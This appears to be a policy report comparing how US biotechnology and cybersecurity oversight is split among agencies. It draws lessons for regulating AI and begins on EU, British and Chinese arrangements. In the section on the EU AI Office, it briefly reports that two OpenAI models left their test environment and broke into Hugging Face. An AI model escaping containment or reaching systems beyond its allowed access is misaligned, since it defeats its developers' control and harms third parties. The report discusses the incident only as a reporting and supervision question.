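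### Products or processes?

The framework's best-known principle is that agencies should regulate the product rather than the process that made it. Suppose one breeder makes a crop resistant to a weedkiller by exposing seeds to chemicals until a useful mutation appears, and another does so by inserting a gene. If the two crops behave alike in the field, they pose the same risks and should get the same review.

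Regulators departed from this almost at once. The framework defined a "new organism" partly by how it was made, since the term covered organisms deliberately formed by combining genetic material from different genera. In 1987 APHIS went further and began to require permits for an engineered plant if its developer had used a plant pest to make it. The standard technique at the time used genetic material from plant pests, so the rule covered most engineered crops, but a developer could avoid the rule by changing technique. In 2011 the Agriculture Department told the lawn-care company Scotts that the rule didn't cover its weedkiller-resistant bluegrass, because Scotts had used no plant pests to make it.

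Two updates tried to restore the principle or at least explain it. In 1992 the White House told agencies to act only where releasing a product posed an "unreasonable" risk, not because a developer had used a particular technique. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products* recounts this history and was the draft of the second update, whose final version came out in January 2017. According to the EPA, the final version contains a table of each agency's responsibilities, and diagrams and case studies to guide developers.

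The Center for Food Safety's *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017) objects that the update only clarified existing responsibilities and changed nothing. That is a fair description, but the White House couldn't have changed much by itself because only Congress could amend the statutes.

### A feed corn in the food supply

In 1998 the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink, a corn engineered to make its own insecticide, but only for animal feed and industrial uses. The insecticide was a protein that broke down slowly in digestion, as many food allergens do, and the EPA couldn't rule out that people would be allergic to it. In September 2000 a coalition of advocacy groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells, and food companies went on to recall about 300 products. The developer, Aventis, gave up its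 EPA registration that October.

Each agency had done roughly what the framework required. APHIS had decided that StarLink corn was no danger to other plants, the EPA had assessed its protein, and the FDA was responsible for keeping unapproved pesticides out of food. But none of them was watching the grain elevators, where farmers delivered StarLink and operators mixed it with other corn. The EPA had left it to the company to make farmers keep the crop separate.

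Government tests later found no evidence that people who reported reactions were allergic to the protein. The case therefore shows a failure to control the crop, but no proven injury. The EPA responded by refusing to approve any more such crops for animal feed alone.

GAO reported in 2008 that StarLink was one of six known cases in which unauthorized engineered crops had gotten into food, animal feed, or crops grown for either use. GAO had no evidence that any of these cases harmed people or animals, although some cost American farmers export sales. It thought the three agencies coordinated well in many respects. Its main criticism was that they had no joint program for monitoring engineered crops after they reached the market.

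### Who regulates an engineered animal?

The 1986 chart made APHIS the lead agency for animals, but the FDA regulated the most famous engineered animal, AquaBounty's salmon. The company had given Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species so that the fish reached market size in roughly half the usual time. It began working with the FDA in 1995. In 2009 the FDA formally explained its legal theory that DNA inserted into an animal is a drug because it is intended to affect the animal's body. The agency approved the salmon in November 2015.

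The awkward legal fit explains only part of those twenty years. AquaBounty had to collect data on several generations of fish, and the project was politically unpopular in states with fishing industries. Even after the approval, Congress held up sales until the government had labeling rules, and the FDA lifted its import ban only in 2019.

The fit still mattered, because a drug reviewer asks mainly whether a product is safe and effective, while many opponents worried that the fish would escape and harm wild salmon. A federal court upheld the FDA's jurisdiction in 2019 but ruled a year later that the agency had not properly examined what would happen if the fish escaped.

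The FDA and the Agriculture Department then fought openly over gene-edited farm animals. Gene editing changes an animal's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In December 2020 the Agriculture Department proposed to take over most regulation of animals modified for farming. The next month it announced an agreement to do so, signed by a senior health department official. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, publicly rejected the agreement and said his agency wouldn't give up its public health role. A new administration took office within days, and the FDA remained the regulator. In April 2025 it approved pigs edited to resist a costly respiratory virus.

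Both sides had a reasonable argument. It is odd to call an edit a drug if the same change could arise in an ordinary herd. But when FDA scientists checked the genomes of some gene-edited hornless cattle, they found stray bacterial DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance, that the developer had missed. Knowing the technique helped them find this fault in the product, so a strict rule against considering the process would have been a mistake.

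Regulatory review of engineered mosquitoes took even longer. The British company Oxitec breeds males that pass on a gene that kills their offspring or, in a later version, only their female offspring, which are the ones that bite. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), gives the dates. Congress set up the NSCEB as an independent body in the legislative branch (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2025).

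| Years | What happened to the mosquito |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | Application to the Agriculture Department for field trials |
| 2011 | The department hands the case to the FDA |
| 2011–2016 | The FDA assesses the environmental effects |
| 2018–2020 | Application to the EPA for field trials |
| 2021–2024 | Field trials under the EPA |

The second transfer came in 2017, when the FDA accepted that a mosquito intended to reduce a mosquito population is a pesticide, not an animal drug. The mosquito still had no US approval for sale after 15 years. Brazilian regulators began their review in 2011 and approved sales in 2020.

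The changes of agency, which NSCEB blames for the delay, were only part of the cause. The FDA cleared a trial in 2016, but residents of the Florida neighborhood where it was planned voted against it. Oxitec also replaced its first mosquito with the later version, which needed its own review.

*Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*, a chapter of NSCEB's April 2025 report, compares mosquitoes modified with biotechnology to similar ones modified without it. Those modified without it went to the EPA and won approval in five years, while the others went to a different agency. The two products had the same purpose but were regulated separately because of how they were made, which the framework was meant to avoid.

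A product can be approved quickly even when several agencies review it. In the 1990s a virus was destroying Hawaii's papayas, and researchers engineered a resistant variety called Rainbow. After several years of field trials, the Agriculture Department, the EPA and the FDA all reviewed it, and they finished in two years. The papaya was an easy case, since growers were desperate and the Agriculture Department had supported the research. But the genetically engineered mosquito took far longer, even though only one agency was responsible for it at a time. That suggests developers lose more time when nobody knows which agency is responsible than when several agencies with known roles review the same product.

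### Splitting cultured meat at harvest

The FDA and the Agriculture Department avoided a long fight over meat grown from animal cells. The FDA regulates most foods and had experience with cell cultures, while the Agriculture Department inspects meat and poultry. Under their March 2019 agreement, the FDA oversees the collection and growth of the cells. The Agriculture Department takes over at harvest, when the company removes the cells from the tank to make food. It inspects the processing and approves the label. The first two companies completed both agencies' reviews in June 2023.

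This division is practical because both agencies can see when harvest happens, whereas no visible event settles whether an edited gene is a drug. In 2020 GAO found that the two agencies had only partly followed its list of good practices for collaboration, but they still finished the first reviews. Their agreement couldn't guarantee companies a market, and in 2024 Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultured meat.

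### Sixteen years to revise a plant rule

Even an agency with undisputed authority can find it hard to update an old rule. In 2000 Congress expanded the Agriculture Department's power over noxious weeds, which it defined as plants that can harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. APHIS could have used this power to review engineered plants for the harm they might do, regardless of how they were made, but it kept reviewing them as possible plant pests.

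The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) traces the agency's attempts to change this. APHIS announced in 2004 that it was considering using its weed power. It proposed a rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew it in 2015. A second proposal, in January 2017, combined the weed power with exemptions for plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. APHIS withdrew that proposal within a year. It finalized a third in May 2020, with exemptions but without the weed power.

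APHIS wrote in 2017 that reviewing engineered plants for pest risk alone was "not sufficient" to identify all their risks. Yet in its 2020 rule, APHIS did not use its authority over noxious weeds, and it did not explain why it was no longer concerned about the risks it had identified. Farming and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 the court struck the rule down.

The court also faulted the evidence for the exemption. APHIS had relied on a 1989 report from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. That report described the risks of conventionally bred plants as manageable. But a 2002 National Academies study found no scientific justification for assuming that all conventionally bred crops have acceptable risks, and APHIS never addressed the contradiction.

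The ruling did not reject the product principle. According to a passage that APHIS quoted, the 2002 study also found that genetic engineering itself creates no new categories of risk. If conventional crops can be risky too, it might make sense to examine risky traits in both kinds of crop. The court rejected the claim that the law required APHIS to use its weed power in this rule, and it left the agency free to adopt the same exemption again with better reasons.

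The effect on developers was immediate. On December 19, 2024, APHIS returned to its earlier rules and set aside the exemptions, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Companies can again petition to have a plant released from regulation, as they first could in 1993. APHIS announced one such petition, for corn, on November 9, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

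### Proposals to repair the framework

Most official reviewers want to keep the framework and improve how agencies run it. In 2017 the National Academies concluded that existing laws gave the agencies considerable flexibility, but that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm them. The Academies recommended more scientific expertise and a single point of entry for developers who don't know where to apply.

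According to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year from 1992 to 2022, and 43 in 2023. Experts told the commission that the FDA had nine employees working on the food safety of engineered plants and microbes, and that the EPA had six reviewing commercial applications for certain microbes. More than 15 federal offices and programs help regulate biotechnology, and none has the power to settle a dispute over jurisdiction.

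To fill that gap, the commission's 2025 report recommends a new White House coordination office that would help the agencies agree on a regulatory path for each type of product. The agencies would keep their legal powers. If they couldn't agree, the White House office that reviews federal regulations would decide.

In January 2026 NSCEB (2026) followed this with 83 policy options. Some would require agencies to sign agreements that name a lead agency, set deadlines and explain how to resolve disagreements. Former officials discussed the plans at an event later that month. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Creating Clear Regulatory Pathways for Biotechnology*, they broadly agreed that clearer regulatory paths were needed, but stressed that progress would depend on leadership and on agencies carrying out the work.

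A White House official with authority to settle disputes between agencies would probably have helped with the mosquito, because that official could have assigned its review to the EPA in 2010. The same authority would have done little about StarLink, where the agencies agreed on their roles but none of them tracked the corn. Preventing that failure would have required monitoring after approval.

Some of the proposals to streamline review would also weaken the protection a second reviewer offers. For instance, NSCEB suggests the EPA could accept APHIS's assessment of whether a plant harms organisms other than its target pest, instead of making its own. The commission wants the United States to compete with China and relies heavily on what developers told it, so it is a better guide to the problems delays cause than to the harm reviews prevented.

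### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 1986 working group decided against a single statute for a reason similar to the one Wang and colleagues give for opposing one set of rules for general-purpose models. The biotechnology approach applies fairly well to software that suggests drug doses or screens loan applicants. The FDA already evaluates medical software by its purpose rather than by the type of model it uses.

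Utah's prescribing software is in a similar position to the mosquito, because it can be seen as a medical device or as something like a doctor. If nobody decides early who is responsible, a company may spend years applying to the wrong regulator, as with the mosquito, or start without the other regulator's approval, as in Utah.

But the framework depends on knowing a product's use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. StarLink corn is the closest biotechnology case, because the same kernel could become cattle feed or a taco shell. The EPA approved it only for feed, and the company's instructions to farmers failed to keep it out of food. A developer's terms of service are a similar barrier. The EPA could respond by requiring a corn variety to be safe for every likely use, but no agency could apply that requirement to a general-purpose model.

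A corn variety also stays much the same from one season to the next, so APHIS can review it once, but an AI developer can update its model at any time. NSCEB has proposed that agencies review a standard microbe once and then concentrate on whatever changes a developer makes to it. This works if regulators understand the microbe well and it stays the same. The shared model in an AI product can change, and it is usually the part that the regulator understands least.

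An AI model can be easier to withdraw than a genetically engineered crop. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June 2026, whereas nobody can recall pollen that has blown into a neighbor's field. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because other people can keep and copy them.

The comparison with AI is weakest for dangers that exist before there is a product. The framework's main controls apply when a company releases an organism or sells something made with it. Federal funding gave agencies some control over contained experiments. Under the 1986 chart, review was only voluntary for privately funded laboratories, though they still needed permits to ship certain organisms. Executive Order 14409 takes a similar approach to private AI developers.

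Voluntary review was easier to defend in biology because researchers usually worked in stages, from a sealed laboratory to a greenhouse, a small field trial and finally a full one, and could learn from each stage before reducing containment. A frontier model, however, may be able to find serious software flaws as soon as its training ends. A thief who copied its weights could use that ability even if the developer never released a product.

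A different part of biotechnology policy may therefore be the better precedent. Wang and colleagues cite two National Research Council reports on dangerous biological research, from 2004 and 2009. The 2004 report recommended that experts review seven kinds of experiment in advance, including attempts to make a disease spread more easily or a vaccine stop working. Such a rule applies to the research itself, but only where the possible harm is severe. Wang and colleagues would accept rules about a model's technical properties under similar conditions.

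Even this precedent applies only partly to AI. A review committee can judge a biologist's plan to make a virus more contagious because the biologist has already named the danger. Reviewers would have much less to judge before a larger AI model is trained, because the training plan may not show which dangerous abilities the model will have.

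## What happened when cybersecurity was divided among agencies?

Over about forty years, Congress and several presidents divided cybersecurity among agencies without an overall plan, often giving an agency a role in response to an attack. In biotechnology, by contrast, a White House group divided the work in a single document. The division of cybersecurity has left both duplication and gaps. A bank's owner may have to report one break-in to several agencies, yet pipelines had no mandatory federal cybersecurity standards of their own until 2021.

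### How the work came to be shared

In 1984 President Reagan gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in protecting sensitive civilian computer systems as well as military ones. Many members of Congress didn't want an intelligence agency setting rules for civilian departments. A 1987 law had the agency that is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write those departments' security standards, while the NSA kept military and intelligence systems. In 2026, civilian and national security officials had much the same argument about testing frontier models.

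The Homeland Security Department, which Congress created in 2002, took on protecting civilian government networks and private infrastructure. In 2018, its cybersecurity staff became an agency within the department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can order civilian departments to fix a dangerous flaw, but it mostly offers private companies advice and help. The FBI investigates computer crime. Under a 2016 presidential directive, if criminals lock a hospital's files, the FBI pursues the criminals and Homeland Security helps the hospital recover.

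Federal policy also recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and financial services, and designates at least one agency to help each sector manage its risks. That agency isn't always the sector's regulator. The Treasury helps the financial sector, for example, but other agencies write most of the sector's security rules. The Energy Department helps electric utilities, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent body, approves and enforces their mandatory standards.

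### What the National Cyber Director can order

In 2018 the White House abolished its post of cybersecurity coordinator, which left no senior official whose main job was to coordinate all these agencies. In 2020 a commission set up by Congress recommended giving that job to a Senate-confirmed director. Congress created the office in a defense act that became law on January 1, 2021. A few weeks earlier, the government had discovered a large hacking campaign against federal departments and companies that used software from SolarWinds.

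The National Cyber Director advises the President, leads work on the national cyber strategy and tells the White House budget office whether agencies' spending plans fit the strategy. The law also requires the office to coordinate efforts to streamline cybersecurity rules. But the Director can't order an agency to issue, change or drop a rule, or direct an FBI investigation or an NSA operation. The office has to rely on persuasion and the President's support, including in its 2026 clash with the Treasury over frontier models.

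### Counting the reporting rules

The best-documented problem with this division is in incident reporting. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security published a count of the federal rules that require private organizations to report cyber incidents. According to *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023), 22 agencies administered 45 requirements, and agencies were considering seven more. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), from the law firm Wiley, includes those seven in its total of 52.

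The rules differ in more than their deadlines:

- Some cover only incidents that cause a "substantial loss", while others cover any disruption or even the possibility of harm.
- The Energy Department wants some reports within an hour, and nuclear operators have one to eight hours. Privacy and consumer-protection rules allow between a week and two months.
- The clock can start when the company discovers the incident, when it reasonably believes one has occurred, or when it formally decides that the incident is reportable.
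- Some agencies have an online form, while others accept a written account by mail, email or fax, or a phone call.

Because the deadlines start at different points, a company with 72 hours from a formal decision can report later than one with a week from discovery, if the first company takes long enough to decide.

A newer count comes from GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), which found 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 require incident reports, to 27 agencies in all. The two counts used different methods, so the rise from 45 to 48 doesn't show a trend. The distribution among sectors is more informative:

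| Sector | Cybersecurity regulations | Regulations that require incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transportation | 22 | 11 |
| Financial services | 19 | 15 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 |
| Health care | 17 | 4 |
| Communications | 8 | 1 |
| Food and agriculture | 1 | 0 |

GAO calls these requirements "potentially" duplicative. The qualification matters because no bank faces all 15 financial rules, many of which cover different kinds of firm. The low figure for energy, however, understates the overlap. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, points out in *CIRCIA Harmonization* that GAO counted the pipeline directives under transportation. Most of an energy company's overlapping duties seem to come from rules for other sectors or for the whole economy.

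A reporting rule can also produce very little information. Ampyx Cyber notes that utilities made 16 reports in the first four years of the electric grid's current reporting standard, and none of the incidents met the standard's definition of reportable.

### One intrusion, several clocks

Suppose a publicly traded company owns a pipeline and an industrial bank, a type of state-chartered bank that a commercial company may own. At 9 a.m. on Monday, its engineers find that ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, has disrupted both businesses. At noon, the bank determines that the disruption is serious enough to report. On Wednesday, the parent company decides that the attack is material, meaning important to investors.

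| Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA, for the pipeline | Identifying the incident | 24 hours: Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Online form or phone call |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), for the bank | Determining that it is serious enough | 36 hours: midnight at the end of Tuesday | Email or phone; no set format |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for the parent | Deciding that it is material | Four business days: the following Tuesday | Public filing |

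The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will add a second duty to report to CISA once its final rule takes effect. That report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the company reasonably believed the incident had occurred, unless an exception applied. If the company paid a ransom, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours. A pipeline with a marine terminal might also have to notify the Coast Guard's reporting center "without delay". State laws apply if the attackers took customers' data, but calling the FBI is voluntary.

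According to Ampyx Cyber, a few financial representatives at a GAO panel in July 2026 described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours and to the SEC within four business days. CIRCIA's deadlines were still to come.

The three recipients in the table want different things. CISA needs technical clues quickly so that it can warn other pipelines, the FDIC needs to know whether customers can reach their money, and investors need to know what the attack might cost. But much of the underlying information is the same, and the people who supply it are often the ones trying to get the systems running again. The SEC filing is also public, so the company has to take care to inform its shareholders without helping the attackers.

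### What companies told the Director

The Office of the National Cyber Director asked for comments on cybersecurity rules in 2023 and got 86 responses, many from trade associations. According to its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), a financial industry council said many chief information security officers reported spending 30 to more than 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance.

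This figure is self-reported by an industry that wants a lighter burden, and nobody audited it. It also doesn't cover incident reporting, because ONCD told respondents to its *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) to leave that subject out. Some compliance work is also useful security work. If a rule makes a bank test its backups, the hours count as compliance, but the bank would probably have wanted to test them anyway.

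Agencies' own cost estimates suggest that reporting is a small part of the burden, so a single reporting form wouldn't remove most of what companies complain about. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) gives an estimated industry cost of $1.4 billion over 11 years for CISA's proposed reporting rule, which would cover about 316,000 organizations. That averages roughly $400 a year for each. A proposed rule that would make many pipeline, railroad and bus operators run a full security program would cost $2.14 billion over ten years for about 293 operators, or roughly $730,000 a year each. Both figures are averages, and a large company in the middle of an attack will spend far more than $400 on its reports.

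Companies also don't agree on a remedy. The trade group for wireless carriers wanted Congress to override state cybersecurity rules. But *Decoding Organizations' Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* (Chang, Fatima and Wong, 2024) reviewed the same 86 responses and found that most respondents preferred collaborative rules for each sector to one set of rules for everyone. Rules that fit each sector closely are hard to keep the same everywhere.

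### Pipelines: a power that nobody used

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for screening airline passengers, has had authority over pipeline security since 2001. Before 2021 it issued only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines, and according to the Congressional Research Service it did not track which companies followed them. Federal auditors found in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014 before growing again. Also in 2018, two members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission publicly suggested moving pipeline security to a different agency, such as the Energy Department, but it stayed with TSA.

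In May 2021 a ransomware attack hit the business systems of Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, and many filling stations in the Southeast ran out of gasoline. CISA learned of the attack from the FBI. CISA's acting director told senators he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency on its own.

TSA then used emergency powers to require critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, look for weaknesses and put specific defenses in place. It had these powers before the attack but had not used them this way. TSA has since issued more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railroads, but by June 2026 it had not finalized the permanent rule it proposed in November 2024.

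### Water: a power that did not hold up

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is both the designated agency for the water sector and its main federal regulator. A 2018 law makes larger water systems assess their own risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. It presented this as an interpretation of existing rules and did not go through the public comment process for a new rule. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the policy in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

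The next month, hackers whom US officials linked to Iran took over a control device at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Workers switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. The attackers had probably used a default password, a weakness that even a basic inspection might have found.

Water is not among the nine sectors in which GAO found cybersecurity regulations, partly because GAO looked at rules for private organizations and local governments run many water systems. The absence also fits the history, since the EPA was willing to act but had a doubtful legal basis. TSA had a sound legal basis but did little with it for years. A coordinator who could bring the agencies together might have prodded TSA to act, but only Congress could have clearly given the EPA the authority it needed.

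### What CIRCIA has achieved so far

Before CIRCIA, no single federal law covered incident reporting across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). The act requires reports to CISA and created a council of agencies to reconcile the existing rules. The council produced the 2023 count of reporting requirements. It also proposed a model definition of a reportable incident, a standard deadline of 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes one has occurred, and a common form that agencies could add questions to.

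Agencies have been slow to follow this advice. By May 2026 Homeland Security had not reported on the status of the council's eight recommendations. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final version, and canceled meetings with industry in the spring of 2026 after its funding lapsed. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

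How much the rule will help depends largely on one exception. A company would not have to report to CISA if it had already given "substantially similar" information to another agency within a similar time, and that agency had an agreement to share reports with CISA. Lawmakers and companies objected that the 2024 proposal was so strict that few existing reports would qualify. With an exception that narrow, CIRCIA would mostly add another report to those companies already file. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The draft was not public in October, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so outsiders couldn't check how well it fit.

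Other efforts have also stalled. A forum in which independent and executive-branch regulators discussed cybersecurity has been inactive since late 2024. The administration paused harmonization work under a 2024 presidential memorandum while it reviewed the memorandum. In a March 2026 strategy, it promised to streamline cyber rules, but by July it had not released an implementation plan. In September 2025 and again in June 2026, GAO asked the Director's office about its role and plans but received no information.

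New requirements keep coming. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that forthcoming rules would give contractors 72 hours to report certain breaches. On December 7, the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to share more threat information voluntarily (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026). Voluntary sharing may bring in useful warnings, but it doesn't merge any of the mandatory reports.

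### What a coordinator could not fix

Several of the agencies with reporting rules are independent commissions, including the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission. The Director can invite them to a meeting but can't make them adopt a common definition. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent regulators to submit significant rules for White House review, which gives the budget office some leverage over new rules but gives the Director none. A Senate bill introduced that May would create a committee under the Director that agencies would have to consult, but they could disregard its advice, and existing rules would not change.

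Independence is only part of the problem. CISA, TSA and the Coast Guard are all in the Department of Homeland Security, but their reporting rules still conflict. The Coast Guard knew of CIRCIA's proposed definition of an incident and declined to use it, saying that its own reports serve a different operational purpose. The Secretary of Homeland Security could direct the three agencies to agree. Giving the Director more power wouldn't help much if the Secretary doesn't use the power that office already has.

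Some differences are also set by statute, so only Congress can change them. Agencies told the 2023 council that a common form might require them to collect information they had no legal authority to collect. The council therefore asked Congress to let agencies adopt its recommendations even where other laws would prevent it. It also asked Congress to exempt incident reports from public-records requests, because a report's protection currently depends on which agency receives it.

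The electric sector has a modest example of how agencies can reduce duplicate reporting without a new law. Utilities can use the Energy Department's form for the separate report that the grid standard requires. The two rules still have different thresholds, but a utility subject to both can describe the incident once.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Harmonizing incident reports is safer than merging reviews, because it doesn't remove a second reviewer. If a company sends the same account of an attack to five agencies, they learn no more than one agency would, and if the company has misunderstood the attack, all five reports will be wrong. Sending one report automatically to every interested agency loses almost no information.

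AI complicates this because the developer and the deployer each see part of an incident. Suppose an update to a general-purpose model makes it misread decimal points. A hospital notices odd doses and a lender notices odd incomes, but only the developer can connect them to the update. Separate reports from all three would be more useful than five copies of the developer's report, because they contain different evidence. Somebody also has to read the reports together, because if the hospital writes only to a health regulator and the lender only to a bank regulator, both regulators may miss the pattern.

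Existing cyber rules might not cover this incident. They mostly concern unauthorized access, lost or corrupted data, and systems that stop working, but here nobody broke in and the service stayed up. An AI reporting rule would need its own definition of an incident, and agencies should find it easier to agree on one before each has written a separate definition.

That opportunity is already shrinking. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, signed that December, gives them 72 hours. In Washington, D.C., the Super Intelligence Force has warned developers not to report late but hasn't published a deadline.

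A single agency that receives reports also needs enough staff to use them. The Congressional Research Service warns that giving one agency more responsibility without more resources could work worse than the current fragmentation, and mentions CISA's shortages in 2025 and 2026. The government's small AI testing center would probably have the same problem if developers sent their reports there.

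## How do the European Union, Britain and China divide the work?

Unlike the United States, the EU has one office that supervises general-purpose models. Britain relies on regulators that already existed, and China requires companies to clear most public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch. In all three places, other authorities supervise many uses of general-purpose AI, so conflicts can still arise.

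| | EU | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supervises the model? | The European Commission's AI Office | No single regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | The Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public |
| Who supervises its uses? | Mostly national authorities | Existing regulators, each in its own field | The Cyberspace Administration and the ministry for each field |
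| Who settles conflicts? | The Commission, if national authorities disagree about a product | The regulators themselves, by agreement | Higher state and Communist Party bodies |

Courts can also settle some of these conflicts, particularly in the EU and Britain.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Under the AI Act, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. Every developer must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, summarize its training data and have a copyright policy, though some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

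These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

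To act against a model, the EU's AI Office only has to show that it poses a serious systemic risk, whoever is using it. US agencies lacked this power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department had to treat access to Anthropic's models as an export.

The office first used its powers on August 24, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. His firm represents developers before the office, so he has seen the process from their side. No fine or withdrawal was known by early December.

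The office may not have the staff to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also depends on developers to report what has gone wrong. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

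By then, developers had to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether the break-in met the Act's definition of one. The office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

### When the model and the product come from one company

National authorities supervise most AI products because the Act's strictest duties for products depend on how the product is used. Lending and hiring, for instance, are "high-risk" uses. But if one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office supervises the product too.

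Suppose a company in Dublin rents a model from OpenAI and sells a tool built on it that ranks job applicants. The AI Office supervises OpenAI's model, and an Irish authority supervises the tool. If OpenAI sold the same tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both. Having one supervisor keeps the office and the national authority from investigating the same company about closely related questions. But two products with the same function can then have different supervisors, depending on whether the seller owns the underlying model.

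If the Irish authority cannot finish investigating the Dublin company without information about OpenAI's model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information. The office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. US bank examiners have no similar way to get information from the developer of a model that a lender rents.

The Act also has a procedure for disagreements between countries. If the Irish authority takes the tool off the market, it must tell the Commission and the other member states. Another country normally has three months to object, and the Commission then has six months to decide whether the ban was justified. A company could therefore wait most of a year for an answer, but it would know that the Commission had to give one.

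The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, gave the AI Office more of this work, including oversight of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee AI in some fields, including law enforcement, border control, courts and financial institutions, even when one company makes both the model and the product. Financial supervisors therefore still oversee a bank's chatbot, and they also have separate rules for technology vendors.

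The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were mostly due to start in August 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The EU's announcement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, republished by Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC), adds that the changes avoid duplication between the AI Act and product-safety law, especially for machinery.

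The delay helps national governments as well as companies. Governments had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities and a single contact point, but only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. The central part of the system was ready before much of the national part, even though national authorities are responsible for most uses.

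Data-protection authorities objected to parts of the omnibus while it was still a proposal. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings national authorities together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, issued a joint opinion. They wanted the law to state clearly that the AI Office's new role would not overlap with the Supervisor's independent oversight of AI in EU institutions. This was a reasonable concern because the office is part of one of those institutions. They also wanted data-protection authorities to be involved when companies test AI on personal data in an EU-level sandbox.

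The AI Office's exclusive authority also covers only the AI Act. Training a model on personal data falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities enforce. In 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train xAI's chatbot Grok. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main EU base takes the lead. If other authorities object to its draft decision and they cannot reach agreement, the European Data Protection Board decides.

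So a developer can satisfy the AI Office and still face an order from Dublin or Rome.

### Britain's regulators and their forum

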